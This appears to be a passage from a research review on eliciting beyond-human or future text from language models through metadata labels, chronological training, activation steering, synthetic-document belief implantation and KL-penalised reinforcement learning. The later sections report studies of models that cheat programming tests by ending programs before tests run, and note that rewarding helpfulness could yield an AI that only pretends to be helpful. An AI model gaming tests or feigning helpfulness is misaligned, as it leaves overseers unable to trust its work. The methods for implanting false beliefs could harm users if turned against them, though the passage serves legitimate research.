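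Even if this ruled out the prompt writer, it would not rule out any other imitator, so fiction would still be by far the likeliest explanation for the 2150 textbook. The corroborating reviews would then have to provide the evidence against novelists and forgers, which they could do only if the model treated them as separate observations rather than as ten paragraphs by one writer.

Hubinger and colleagues recognise that their proposals depend heavily on models using clues in the prompt, which GPT-3.5 did not always do in their newspaper tests. They propose testing this with a passage from an electromagnetism textbook, altered so that space has seven dimensions. A model might continue with the original three-dimensional text as if the change were a misprint, which would suggest that it disregards surprising evidence. It might switch to science fiction, which would suggest that it treats such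 evidence as a sign of fiction. Or it might work out the correct physics for seven dimensions, which is the result that a user relying on unusual evidence needs.

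## Dates, sources and quality scores as trusted labels

One imitator could have written everything in a prompt, so extra reviews and details add little evidence. Developers could get around this by labeling every training text with its true date, source or citation count, in a separate field that the text's writer can't access. A user would then enter the desired date, source or citation count in that field.

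### A field that writers cannot fill in

A commenter on janus's essay about simulators proposed this idea in reply to the reader who expected only a human's impression of a hostile superintelligence. The commenter suggested marking every scientific publication in the training data with a special token, its date and its citation count. After training, a user would enter the token, a future date and a high citation count, and the model would have to work out where research on the user's question was heading.

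The reader took this for further training of a finished model, and imagined scoring papers for plausibility and then asking for the highest-scoring paper of 2040. The method would be worthwhile even if only a few such papers were right. The commenter explained that the labels had to be there from the start of training. Nearly every text that mentions a publication from 2040 is science fiction. But a novel written in 1987 and set in 2040 would be labeled 1987, so only texts written in 2040 would have the label 2040. A source label would likewise separate journals from amateur speculation. The model would only have to predict that *Nature* will not become a crank journal within twenty years.

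The proposal addresses the premise that a claim of superhuman authorship is easy to write. A novelist can type any date into a story, but cannot change the date that the training set's builders recorded for it. A text written before 2040 is therefore very unlikely to carry the label 2040, even if that date appears in the story.

Dates are harder to forge than sources or quality scores. Groups of researchers can inflate quality scores such as citation counts by citing one another. A novelist can't publish at a journal's web address without the journal's consent, but *Nature* has published short science-fiction stories, so a correct source label doesn't guarantee that a text is nonfiction.

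Hubinger and colleagues describe a design they credit to Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds. The builders would put each text's web address and date, in random order, between special tokens and insert this block at random points in the text. The model would then learn to predict labels from text as well as text from labels. A user could stop after any passage, open a new block, and read the model's estimate of the passage's source and date. As a rough check on a page generated under the label 2040, the user could delete the label and have the model date the page. A confident answer of 2015 would suggest that the page contains little from the future, although a model might never give a future year for any page.

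### What a small error rate does

A label helps only as far as the predictor trusts it. Suppose the predictor expects one document in a million to be a real text of the requested kind, and one in ten thousand to have the requested label by mistake. Then

$$P(\text{genuine}\mid\text{label})=\frac{10^{-6}}{10^{-6}+10^{-4}}\approx 0.0099,$$

or about 1 percent. The other 99 percent of samples would continue mislabelled texts. This is still a great improvement on the one in a hundred million that a bare announcement got in the earlier example. Other evidence would now have to supply fewer than 7 bits to make the odds even, instead of almost 27. The failures would also be more sober than usual. Swapping two digits turns 2004 into 2040, so many of them might be ordinary papers from 2004.

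The result depends on how often a label wrongly gives the year 2040. If one label in ten thousand is wrong, but only one in a thousand of those wrong labels gives 2040, the relevant error rate is one in ten million. The probability that the date is genuine is then 91 percent.

Better labelling eventually creates a different problem. A builder could have a program reject every date later than the day of collection. No training document would then be labelled 2040, even by mistake. The data would contain no direct evidence of what text follows that label, so the continuation would depend on how the network extends what it learned about earlier years.

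Hubinger and colleagues give some reasons why a model might treat a future date label as possibly genuine. Its training data already span many years, so someone could plausibly extend them, and developers sometimes take a model trained on data up to 2021 and train it further on data from 2022. But if the model learns that data collection ended on a fixed date, it will assign no probability to a later date being genuine, which leaves a mistake as the only explanation.

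Hubinger and colleagues also recommend that developers commit in advance to keeping all training labels as accurate as they can, and make this as obvious to the model as possible, so that it never explains a future label as a deliberate falsehood. The user's 2040 label is false, since nobody has published anything in 2040 yet. They think this is acceptable as long as false labels never appear in training, because the model should learn to predict the data its developers collect for training, which doesn't include users' prompts. They add that a network might instead learn to predict any stream of text that looks like its training data. Such a network would have reason to take users' false labels into account too.

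A published promise is text that anyone could write, so a long record of accurate labels would probably persuade a predictor more. Existing date labels have a poor record. *TiMoE* (2025) trained separate small models on text from different periods. It sorted web pages by the date a program downloaded them, and warned that this often differs from the date of writing. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) also lists wrong publication dates as a source of error in its training data.

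To request future text, a user needs a label that excludes older writing. Even an accurate download date doesn't do this, because a program could download a page from 2012 in 2040. *SciTBERT* (2026), a series of models for scientific text, uses a more cautious date, the latest time at which someone could have produced the text, which suits its aim of keeping later knowledge out of earlier models. But a label meaning "written in 2040 or before" would also fit a paper from 2012.

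### Models trained with labels

Several groups have trained models on labeled documents, mostly with source labels and mostly to make training more efficient. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web domain before its text for the first 90 percent of training and left the domain out for the rest. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model did as well on ten benchmarks after 160 billion tokens as a model trained without the domains did after 240 billion.

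The labels also affected how the model answered questions after training. On one set of commonsense questions, it got 54.7 percent right with no label, 60.9 percent with the address of a trivia site and 53.6 percent with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. Gao and colleagues also invented a suitable address for each benchmark, such as that of a nonexistent quiz site. This raised the average score of the model trained with labels from 56.7 to 57.2, but raised an ordinary model's only from 55.7 to 55.8.

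The model responded sensibly to invented addresses that it had probably never seen, which is encouraging for someone who wants to enter 2040 as a date. However, people already knew the answers to all these questions, and the gain was half a point. Meaningless labels also sped up training when scrambled codes replaced the addresses, and Gao and colleagues conclude that labels help mainly by grouping documents from the same source. No documents are grouped under 2040, so asking for that year works only if the network has learned that years come in order.

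Their labels were also ordinary text, a line beginning with "URL" that any writer could put at the top of a page. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, reserved two new tokens for marking the label, which is necessary if the label is to resist forgery. They trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and compared full web addresses with topics and a quality score, a classifier's rating of each page's educational value from 0 to 5.

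Only the addresses made training faster. The quality score was nearly useless, even when the researchers asked for the top score. Doing so raised the model's average over nine benchmarks from 46.6 to 47.0, compared with 46.7 for a model trained without labels. One likely reason is that a classifier computed the score from the text itself, so the score added little that the model could not infer from the text. A date or citation count comes from outside the text and can add new information. *Beyond URLs* (2025) later found that fine-grained labels speed up training while coarse ones make no noticeable difference, so the quality score may also have had too few levels to help.

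Fan and colleagues also tried exaggerating a label's effect. If a label doubles a word's probability from 2 to 4 percent, their method raises that factor of two to a power, such as 1.5, which brings the probability to about 5.7 percent before rescaling. Applied to a future date, this would exaggerate whatever the date already suggested to the model, so if the date suggested science fiction, the output would become more like science fiction.

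Much larger models now use labels too. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an open model with 11 billion active parameters whose training texts began with their type, language, domain and source. Dates are less common. *MAPLE* (2026) found a modest but consistent benefit from labelling news by place of origin, and suggests adding publication dates so that a model could tell which year's president a question is about.

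Labels may even make a network worse at detecting text that doesn't fit its label. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) studied artificial languages with known rules. Models trained with labels became worse at inferring the source from the text alone, so they performed worse when a prompt was short and had no label. A network that always receives the source in a label gains less from learning to infer it from the text. If real language works the same way, such a network might be slower to detect that the page it is writing under the label 2040 reads like a page from 2015. It would then follow the label more closely, but would have no more information about 2040.

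### Training in date order

Hubinger and colleagues also suggest training a model on text in the order it was written. At each step, the model would predict text written later than anything it had seen, so a request for text from the near future would resemble the task it was trained on.

Hubinger and colleagues point out a difficulty with longer intervals. If the data have no gaps, every example is a prediction over a very short time, but if the developer leaves large gaps, there are few examples. Going from 2026 to 2040 is a jump of 14 years, and a collection covering 1999 to 2024 has room for only one such jump without overlap. They think repeating many short predictions might reach further, though errors in the early ones would carry over into the later ones.

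The order alone may also teach a network less about forecasting than it seems to. Most of each new batch of documents resembles the last, so the network can predict it well by adapting to recent text, without forecasting anything. Date labels would at least show how far ahead each text lies.

*Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) trained the ChronoGPT series in this order, starting with text up to December 1999 and adding later text step by step. Nearly all of the yearly models beat the older models BERT and GPT-2 on two language benchmarks, so the order does not prevent useful learning. *DatedGPT* (2026) instead trained twelve separate models from scratch, with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024 and 1.3 billion parameters each. SciTBERT also starts from scratch for each year. These projects aim to stop a model from using hindsight when researchers test it on past events. They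 do not involve writing later documents, but series like these could test the proposal. If the texts had date labels, a researcher could give the 2013 model the label 2024 and measure whether real papers from 2024 became more probable.

In the closest existing work, *Future Language Modeling from Temporal Document History*, Li and Flanigan (2024) tried to predict the abstracts of future papers on language processing. They trained their models on 37,816 abstracts from 2003 to 2019, adjusted them using abstracts from 2020, and tested them on 5,529 from 2021. Their method adds a small network to GPT-2. This network extrapolates the change in each word's use over previous years to the coming year, and raises or lowers the word's probability accordingly. In the best version, the adjustment also depends on the preceding text of the abstract.

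Real abstracts from 2021 were more probable under this model than under GPT-2 trained in the ordinary way. The gain was about 0.2 bits per token over a version trained on all the earlier abstracts, and 0.09 bits over the best one trained only on recent years. Language researchers then judged 100 generated abstracts from each system, without being told which system had written them:

| Judgment | Ordinary GPT-2, all years | Li and Flanigan's best model |
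|---|---|---|
| New topic | 8% | 33% |
| New problem | 17% | 17% |
| New method | 25% | 50% |
| Clear and correct method | 42% | 100% |

Li and Flanigan warn that "new" means only closer to recent research, and that the model cannot produce a topic or method it has never seen. One abstract it wrote proposes grouping names with an "unsupervised clustering algorithm" and reports beating the best existing systems by a large margin, though nobody had run that experiment. The model had learned which words were becoming popular and how abstracts usually end.

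Its method adjusts the word probabilities directly for the coming year, so the model has no way to treat the adjustment as false. The results therefore give some idea of what a fully trusted date could achieve with a small model and a jump of one or two years. The adjustment produced modest foresight about trends but no discoveries.

*Time-R1* (2025) asked a later model for news from a stated future month, January 2025. In its example, a generated story about AI's effect on technology shares scored 0.67 for similarity in meaning to a real headline about AI and technology investors. A journalist in 2024 could easily have guessed that theme, so one such match is weak evidence of access to the future.

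Stronger models would do better, but even a model that fully accepts the label *Nature*, 2040 has to predict the results of experiments that nobody has done. It may make up plausible measurements, just as the small model made up a large margin. The method is better suited to proofs and computer programs, because a user can check them without trusting any report of an experiment.

### Scores higher than any in the data

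A user can ask for something better than anything in the training data by specifying an extreme citation count or quality score. The predictor's inference from such a score should depend on how errors in scores arise.

Let a text's quality $Q$ and the error $N$ in its label be independent, each following a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The label is $L=Q+N$. Since quality and error vary equally, the best guess credits each with half of the label:

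$$E[Q\mid L]=\frac{L}{2}.$$

A label of 6 therefore implies an expected quality of 3. About one text in 90,000 has a label that high, while one in 740 has a quality of at least 3, so the user gets a text much less exceptional than the one requested. Still, requesting a higher label always raises the expected quality. A label of 10 implies an expected quality of 5, which only one text in 3.5 million reaches.

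The middle column below keeps the normal errors. In the right-hand column, one label in a thousand has a gross error, such as a misplaced decimal point or a count copied from the wrong paper. These gross errors come from a Cauchy distribution with a scale of 10, in which enormous values are rare but not extremely rare.

| Requested label | Expected quality, normal errors | Expected quality, 1 gross error in 1,000 |
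|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 0.02 |

If some scores are grossly wrong, the best score to request is a little above 5. Above that, an error soon becomes the likelier explanation for the score, so a user who asks for 100 gets an almost exactly average text. The calculation is the same as the one for mislabelled dates.

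Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove general versions of both results in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, named after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. They consider a score equal to true value plus independent error, and select only cases that score above a threshold. If the error is heavy-tailed enough and the true value has much thinner tails, the expected true value of the selected cases falls back to the overall average as the threshold rises. If the probability of large errors instead drops off fast enough, the expected true value grows without limit. For the heavy-tailed errors they cover, when two errors add up to a huge total, one of them usually accounts for almost all of it.

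The favourable result requires true value to have no upper bound, but people wrote the training data, and there may be a limit to how well people can write. If there is, a predictor that has learned this limit will infer at most that level of quality from any score, however thin the tails of the error. A user who wants better writing than that needs a network that extrapolates the relation between score and quality beyond the best human writing.

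*Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* (O'Hagan and Pericchi, 2012) reviews fifty years of statistical work on a closely related problem, in which two sources of information disagree. Models built on normal distributions produce a compromise, even when it contradicts both sources. Models with heavy-tailed distributions tend to follow one source and give less and less weight to the other as the conflict grows. Here, the two sources are the label and everything the predictor has learned about how well people write.

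It is unclear whether the errors in real labels are light-tailed or heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, networks that score text for use in training. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, which suggests but does not prove that the errors are too. Citation counts seem more dangerous, since a few papers collect tens of thousands of citations for reasons that have little to do with being right, such as supplying a widely used dataset. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* advises against optimising too hard for a measure with heavy-tailed error.

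Kwa and colleagues also note that error and true value are probably not independent in practice, in which case light tails can fail to help. For example, raters might judge very good and very bad texts perfectly but make normally distributed errors, with a standard deviation of 2, on texts whose quality lies between −1 and 1. Nearly all extremely high scores would then belong to middling texts that raters happened to overrate, and the expected quality would level off at 1, no matter how high a score the user requests.

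### Models asked for a stated return

Researchers working on robots and games have directly tested asking a network for a high score. A Decision Transformer is a network similar in type to a language model, trained on records of past behaviour. Each record contains situations, actions and the return, which is the total reward still to come. The network learns to predict the next action from the situations, returns and earlier actions. A user then enters a high return, and the network chooses the actions that would normally precede it.

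In the essay on simulators, janus called the Decision Transformer a supreme counterexample to the idea that a model trained to imitate can do no better than those it imitates. According to janus, it had matched the best methods for learning from recorded data despite training on random behaviour. A commenter disputed this, saying that the original paper used random data only in a toy example, and that when the commenter's own group tried standard random datasets, the model reached only 4 percent of what it achieved with expert data.

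The figure comes from *RvS* (2021), by Emmons and colleagues. They compared methods on three simulated robots that learn to run or hop, using a scale on which random behaviour scores 0 and an expert 100. The averages were:

| Training data | Plain imitation | Imitating the best 10% | Decision Transformer | Best value-based method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random behaviour | 2.9 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 10.1 |
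| Practice runs up to medium skill | 26.9 | 59.7 | 62.0 | 77.1 |
| Medium skill | 56.9 | 58.1 | 61.4 | 74.8 |
| Medium and expert skill | 71.7 | 104.3 | 100.8 | 102.2 |

Value-based methods estimate how much reward each action will lead to and choose accordingly. The 4 percent is 3.9 divided by 100.8. This result refutes the claim that Decision Transformers match the best methods when they learn from random data. It is weaker evidence about whether they can surpass their data, since 3.9 is slightly above random behaviour and even the best method scored only 10.1. But plain imitation scored 2.9, so asking for a high return raised the score by only one point.

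In the practice runs, which are more informative, the Decision Transformer did more than twice as well as plain imitation, but hardly better than a model that copied the best tenth of the runs. Asking for a high return seems to work mainly by getting the model to imitate the best demonstrations. This helps when good demonstrations exist, but does little for someone who wants text better than any in the collection.

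In the same paper, the return-based model trained on data from a medium and an expert walker scored about 70 when asked for 100 and about 105 when asked for 110. It could imitate either walker but nothing in between. A language model asked for an unfamiliar score might similarly imitate the nearest familiar kind of author. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that training does not constrain what a model does when asked for a return far above any in the data. *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) notes that the requested return should be high and should also occur in the dataset, and that one number cannot fully satisfy both conditions.

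High returns can also come from luck, as *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) argues. Suppose a safe action always returns 5, and a gamble returns 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. Every record with a return of 10 contains the gamble, so a model asked for 10 will gamble every time and get an average return of 1. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) lists this among the known limits of such methods. The same problem can occur with citation counts. If bold claims usually fail but occasionally make a paper famous, a model asked for a paper with ten thousand citations will make a bold claim that is usually wrong.

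The best evidence for janus's side comes from requests for a particular outcome rather than a score. In one task in *RvS*, a robot arm had to complete several kitchen chores, and no demonstration contained all of them in sequence. A model given the finished state of the kitchen as its goal scored 60.3, against 51.5 for plain imitation and 1.1 for a model asked for a high reward. In a set of mazes, where success also required joining parts of different routes, a model given the destination scored 53.5, against 16.7 for plain imitation and 25.6 for a model asked for a high reward. So imitation can go beyond its demonstrations by recombining them. The equivalent label for text would describe the result itself, such as the exact theorem a proof establishes. A user could then enter an unproved theorem, and the model would have to assemble a proof from the steps of known ones.

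## Changing the model instead of persuading it

Reviews, signatures and labels give a predictor better reasons to accept an attribution. A developer can instead change the predictor itself. In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that some requests can only work this way. His example was a request for the work of alignment researchers who had spent decades in a stable world where no hostile AI took over. He argued that a prompt only conditions the model's distribution over texts, and that writing from that world belongs to a different distribution, so someone would have to modify the model's internals to get it.

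A commenter objected that the training data already contain many texts about worlds other than ours, including all of fiction. The commenter suggested that a carefully written prompt might get the model to treat "a post from a researcher in 2050" as a serious extrapolation of current trends. Wentworth replied that people in our world wrote all of that fiction. The user wants what a researcher in the safer world would actually write, but the fiction contains only what people here imagine such a researcher would write.

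Wentworth conceded that because forum posts span many years, a network might learn how they change over time and extend the trend to 2050. But every post comes from the same world, so a network could not learn from the data how writing differs in a world that is safe from AI. He allowed one exception, a prompt containing a program that simulates researchers in such a world. Anyone who could write that program could already simulate the researchers without the model.

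### Seeing and setting

Suppose it rains on 30 percent of nights and rain always leaves the pavement wet. On 5 percent of the other nights, a street-cleaning lorry wets it. Someone who sees a wet pavement in the morning should put the chance that it rained at $0.30/(0.30+0.70\times0.05)$, or about 90 percent. Someone who wets the pavement with a hose learns nothing about whether it rained, so their estimate should stay at 30 percent. The pavement is equally slippery in both cases. Setting a variable to a value has the same effects as the variable taking that value on its own, but it gives no evidence about the variable's usual causes.

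For an ideal predictor, the variable to set would be the source of the text. If a developer sets the source $s$ to a superhuman author $g$, only one term remains of the predictor's usual average over sources:

$$P(\text{next}\mid\text{prompt},\ \text{set } s=g)=P(\text{next}\mid g,\text{prompt}).$$

The intervention removes the prior odds of one to a billion from the calculation, along with the possibility that a novelist or forger wrote the text. This leaves only the model's prediction of what $g$ would write, which the intervention does not improve.

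No part of a real network is labeled "author", so a developer has to find out where and how the network represents one. Hubinger and colleagues would welcome tools that directly change a model's understanding of the world, for example by removing other AIs from it or producing a counterfactual history, though they do not think their approach strictly needs such tools.

Wentworth warned that setting one broad fact may not be enough. Suppose the model gives humanity a one in a million chance of avoiding an AI takeover, and a developer fixes only the fact that no takeover happens. If the model then fills in the most likely history, that history may include a nuclear war or an asteroid impact that leaves few people writing research papers. The developer would have to specify the researchers' circumstances in detail. Similarly, "the author is superhuman" leaves open whether the author is honest,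 what it knows about physics, and whether it is trying to teach anyone.

### Editing internal activity

Each layer of a network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, as the network processes text. In the simplest form of activation steering, researchers average the activations over texts that have some property and subtract the average over texts that lack it. They then add the difference, called a steering vector, to the model's activations while it generates text.

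Chess is useful for testing edits to a model's picture of an author because researchers can measure a player's skill. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) describes language models that predict chess moves and internally represent the players' skill. Adding a skill vector raised the models' win rate against the lowest level of the chess program Stockfish. In games that began from a randomly initialised board, the win rate doubled for an 8-layer model and increased by a factor of 2.6 for a 16-layer one. In games from the standard starting position, it rose only slightly.

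A likely reason for the difference is that a strange position looks like the work of weak players, so a good predictor continues with weak moves. The edit overrides that inference. The standard starting position contains no evidence of weak play, so the edit has much less to override. If this explanation is right, overriding the model's inference about the author released an ability that the prompt had suppressed.

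*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studies Maia-2, a network that predicts which move a human with a given rating will play. The researchers collected more than a million positions in which the model predicts a serious mistake for a weak player and the best move for a strong one. They then trained probes to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, in the model's activations. The probes were about 96 percent accurate, and their accuracy barely changed with the player's rating. So the network still represents a threat when it predicts that a player will overlook it.

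They also tried to recover the strong player's move while leaving the rating low. One method amplified internal features associated with the relevant concept. The other retrained only the final layer, which turns the activations into a choice of move, with a separate version for each concept. The best-move rates were:

| Edit | Players rated below 1200 | Players rated 1800 to 1999 |
|---|---|---|
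| None | 14.4% | 89.4% |
| Amplify random features | 16.3% | 89.4% |
| Amplify relevant features | 42.7% | 90.7% |
| Retrain the final layer | 82.8% | 91.2% |

When the researchers trained the new layer only on activations from the highest rating, most of the gain from retraining remained (80.0 percent in the lowest band). The weak player's activations therefore contain most of what the model needs to choose the better move. But a layer retrained for one concept generally made play worse in positions that depended on other concepts, so Jiao and colleagues had not found a general setting for playing well. The target moves were also the ones the model already chose at its highest rating, so a user could have got them by entering that rating. The experiment could not show whether any edit would make the model play better than it does at that rating.

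For language models, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, measured how edits combine with evidence in the prompt. They asked the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B whether it would say various statements, such as one typical of a psychopath. The prompt contained up to 128 earlier answers in keeping with the personality, and the researchers also added a steering vector of varying strength. They fitted the odds $o$ that the model would answer in character with

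$$\log o = a\,m+b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha},$$

where $m$ is the strength of the vector, $N$ is the number of examples, and the other letters are constants. In this model, $b$ represents the prior odds, the examples add evidence, and the edit moves the prior. Its predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour.

On this account, steering changes the prior that makes a claim of superhuman authorship so hard to believe, but only by a limited amount. Truly setting the author, by contrast, would make the evidence irrelevant. Suppose the prior odds are 30 bits against the claim, and the strongest usable edit removes 10. The remaining odds are still about a million to one against. Evidence also accumulates as the model writes, so a few sentences typical of an imitator could cancel a constant shift.

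Bigelow and colleagues found that the vector's effect on the log odds was roughly linear only within a range of vector strengths, and that behaviour stopped changing predictably when the vector was too strong. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect on one small model, phi-4-mini-instruct. They point out that steering cannot change a model's belief in a concept that the model does not represent at all. They also tested only choices between fixed answers, on tasks they expected the model to do almost perfectly after enough examples.

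Finding a representation does not guarantee control over the writing. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes a vector computed from a base model's activations. Adding it to the activations of a version of the model trained to reason made that version backtrack, meaning that it went back over earlier steps, but adding it to the base model's own activations did not. A developer could likewise find the vector that represents the author's ability in a base model, add it to the model's activations, and see no change in the text.

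### Documents that assert a new fact

Developers can also change what a model takes to be true by training it further. In synthetic document fine-tuning, another model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and news reports that take some fact for granted, and the developer trains the target model to predict them. Hubinger and colleagues regard fine-tuning on documents as a way to give a model far more evidence than fits in a prompt. On that view, fine-tuning is still a kind of persuasion, but it changes the weights, so the model continues to treat the fact as true without seeing the documents again.

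Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared this method with a persuasive prompt and with AlphaEdit, which rewrites individual associations in the weights. They tried to implant 24 false facts, mostly one at a time, in the 70-billion-parameter chat model Llama 3.3. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F (the usual temperature is 350 °F). For each fact, they trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They then gave it tasks that depended on the fact only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

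Both the prompt and the documents got the model to use the false fact in such tasks, while AlphaEdit mostly failed. To challenge the belief, the researchers told the model that someone had just trained it on something false and that it should answer from first principles. They also had another model argue against the fact for four turns. The model usually gave up the belief if it came from the prompt, but mostly kept it if it came from the documents. Longer reasoning barely weakened the belief from documents, at least up to about 1,200 tokens.

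The method was much less reliable for facts that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. In a stricter test on a smaller model, Slocum and colleagues trained probes to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. The probes detected most of the falsehoods, but missed all the invented events set after the model's training data ended and three of the five set shortly before. A developer who wanted a model to accept a superhuman author would therefore have more success implanting the claim that an AI wrote a textbook in 2027 than the claim that a book arrived from the year 4000.

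Fine-tuning separately for every fact takes a lot of compute. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained one model to accept any fact placed in a special field of its prompt. They generated about 10,000 false facts and a few hundred documents for each, and trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 to predict each document after seeing its fact in the field. Then they entered facts that they had not used in training. Jermyn's proposal for a textbook from the future imagined a similar model, with a separate input for observations about the world.

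An answer counted as a success only if the model acted on the fact and did not mention the field or the system prompt as its source. On simple questions, the success rate was 9 percent for the original model, 65 percent after training on 100 facts, and 86 percent after training on 10,000. These tests used new facts from the same generator as the training facts. The success rate was lower for false facts from two public datasets. A tool that translates a model's activations into words often produced words such as "wrong" while the original model processed a false fact. For the trained model, it produced such words no more often than for a true fact.

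This belief was still weaker than one from fine-tuning on a single fact. The model abandoned it more often when a user insisted that authoritative sources disagreed. The model also did worse on events set after its training data ended, because it tended to attribute them to the prompt. The publication of a textbook in 2040 would be such an event. Sutradhar and Roger then raised the success rate by adding a reward for using the fact without naming its source, but they warn that this reward trains directly against one of their measures of belief.

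An implanted belief can pass all such tests and still fail to act as a real belief would. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) studied models that learn to cheat on programming tasks, for example by ending a program before the tests run. Learning to cheat can make a model misbehave much more widely. A prompt during training that calls the cheating acceptable prevents this wider misbehavior, so the researchers tried to get the same protection from about 56,000 documents with a similar message.

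After training on the documents, Llama 3.3 approved of the cheating in every test, including debates against it. But once it had learned to cheat, its misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, higher than the 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. A second experiment used documents to link cheating with particular ethical views that the model had not previously connected with it, and models that learned to cheat adopted those views. Jose and Stastny conclude that, at the scale they tested, documents can create a new association but do not easily override an old one.

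The association between claims of superhuman authorship and fiction is old and appears throughout the training data. Fine-tuning on documents might get a model to affirm in conversation that a superhuman AI wrote the textbook, but the model might still continue the textbook as a novelist would. This is a guess, because Jose and Stastny tested how beliefs affect later training, not how they affect a continuation.

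### The model's idea of a superhuman author

Even after a perfect intervention, the model still predicts what the chosen author would write. If the network's representation of a superintelligence comes from novels, setting the author to "superintelligence" makes the model write like a superintelligent character in a novel. The edit stops the model from discounting the claim, but it doesn't add any knowledge of physics. The output may get worse, because the predictor can no longer assume that the cataloguer made a typing error and predict the sound textbook from 2015.

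Synthetic documents have the same limit, because a present-day model writes them. It could write forty thousand admiring reviews of a book on quantum gravity without supplying a theory of quantum gravity. If the reviews quoted the book, the same model would have to write the quotations, and they would teach the target model that superhuman authors write at the present-day model's level.

If a network represents ability along a scale, a developer might be able to push it past the best human, but the chess experiments offer little support for this. The highest rating that Maia-2 accepts is "2000 or above", which covers everyone from good club players to world champions. Bigelow and colleagues found that steering works only within a limited range, which also suggests that pushing much further would be more likely to break the model than to make it more capable. Hubinger and colleagues argue,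 more optimistically, that a predictor could write as a person more able than any in its data if it predicted that such a person would exist under some condition, though it could not exceed what any conceivable human could do.

A model may represent an author who is right much better than one who is superhuman, because its training data contain millions of correct statements by ordinary people. The model in the earlier example had inferred the cause of a disease but would write "unknown", as textbook authors do. Setting the author to "correct and fully informed about this disease" might make the model write the cause instead. None of these experiments used a question whose answer people do not know, so they did not test this possibility.

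### Rewarding correct results

Reinforcement learning does not require anyone to describe the author. The model writes answers, a program or a person scores them, and training makes highly scored answers more probable. Developers often subtract a penalty for drifting away from the base model. Write $\pi_0(x)$ for the probability that the base model gives to an answer $x$, $\pi(x)$ for the trained model's probability, and $r(x)$ for the reward. Training then tries to maximise

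$$J(\pi)=E_\pi[r(x)]-\beta\,E_\pi\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}\right].$$

The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two models make the same predictions and grows as their predictions differ more. $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible model under this objective is

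$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the short proof. Substituting $\pi^*$ into the objective turns it into

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,E_\pi\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi^*(x)}\right].$$

The first term is a constant. The average in the second term is the divergence from $\pi^*$, which is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$.

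This is Bayes' rule with the base model as the prior. For two answers $x$ and $y$,

$$\frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi^*(y)}=\frac{\pi_0(x)}{\pi_0(y)}\times e^{(r(x)-r(y))/\beta},$$

so the last factor acts as a likelihood ratio. If a checker gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one, the ratio is $e^{1/\beta}$. The table applies it to a base model that answers correctly once in a billion attempts.

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Likelihood ratio | Bits of evidence | Correct answers after ideal training |
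|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1 in 370 million |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 14 | 1 in 45,000 |
| 0.05 | 490 million | 29 | 33% |
| 0.04 | 72 billion | 36 | 98.6% |

The smaller the penalty weight, the more evidence the reward counts as. At a weight of 0.05, it counts as much as 20 independent observations, each favouring the correct answer by a factor of 2.7. The possibility that one person wrote all ten reviews limited how much evidence the user could provide, but the developer chooses how much the reward counts. Hubinger and colleagues describe the update with no penalty as infinite. Korbak and colleagues show that the ideal model then writes only the highest-scoring texts, even if that means repeating one answer forever.

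The prior here is also much higher than the prior for a superhuman author. It is the base model's chance of writing a correct answer after the prompt, whichever author it infers. A correct proof earns the reward even if the model wrote it as dialogue for a character in a novel. Sampling many answers and keeping only those that pass the checker gives a similar distribution without training.

However, the reward has to come from a good check. Hubinger and colleagues note that rewarding helpfulness could produce a helpful AI or one that pretends to be helpful, since both would score well. If human raters reward a chapter on quantum gravity for being convincing, training conditions the model on convincing the raters, which a skilled forger can also do.

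Training may not reach the ideal result that the formula describes. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a common method compares several answers to the same question and trains the model on differences in their rewards. If every answer is wrong, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from the question. If the model's chance of success is one in a billion, a training run that draws a million answers has about a one in a thousand chance of producing even one correct answer.

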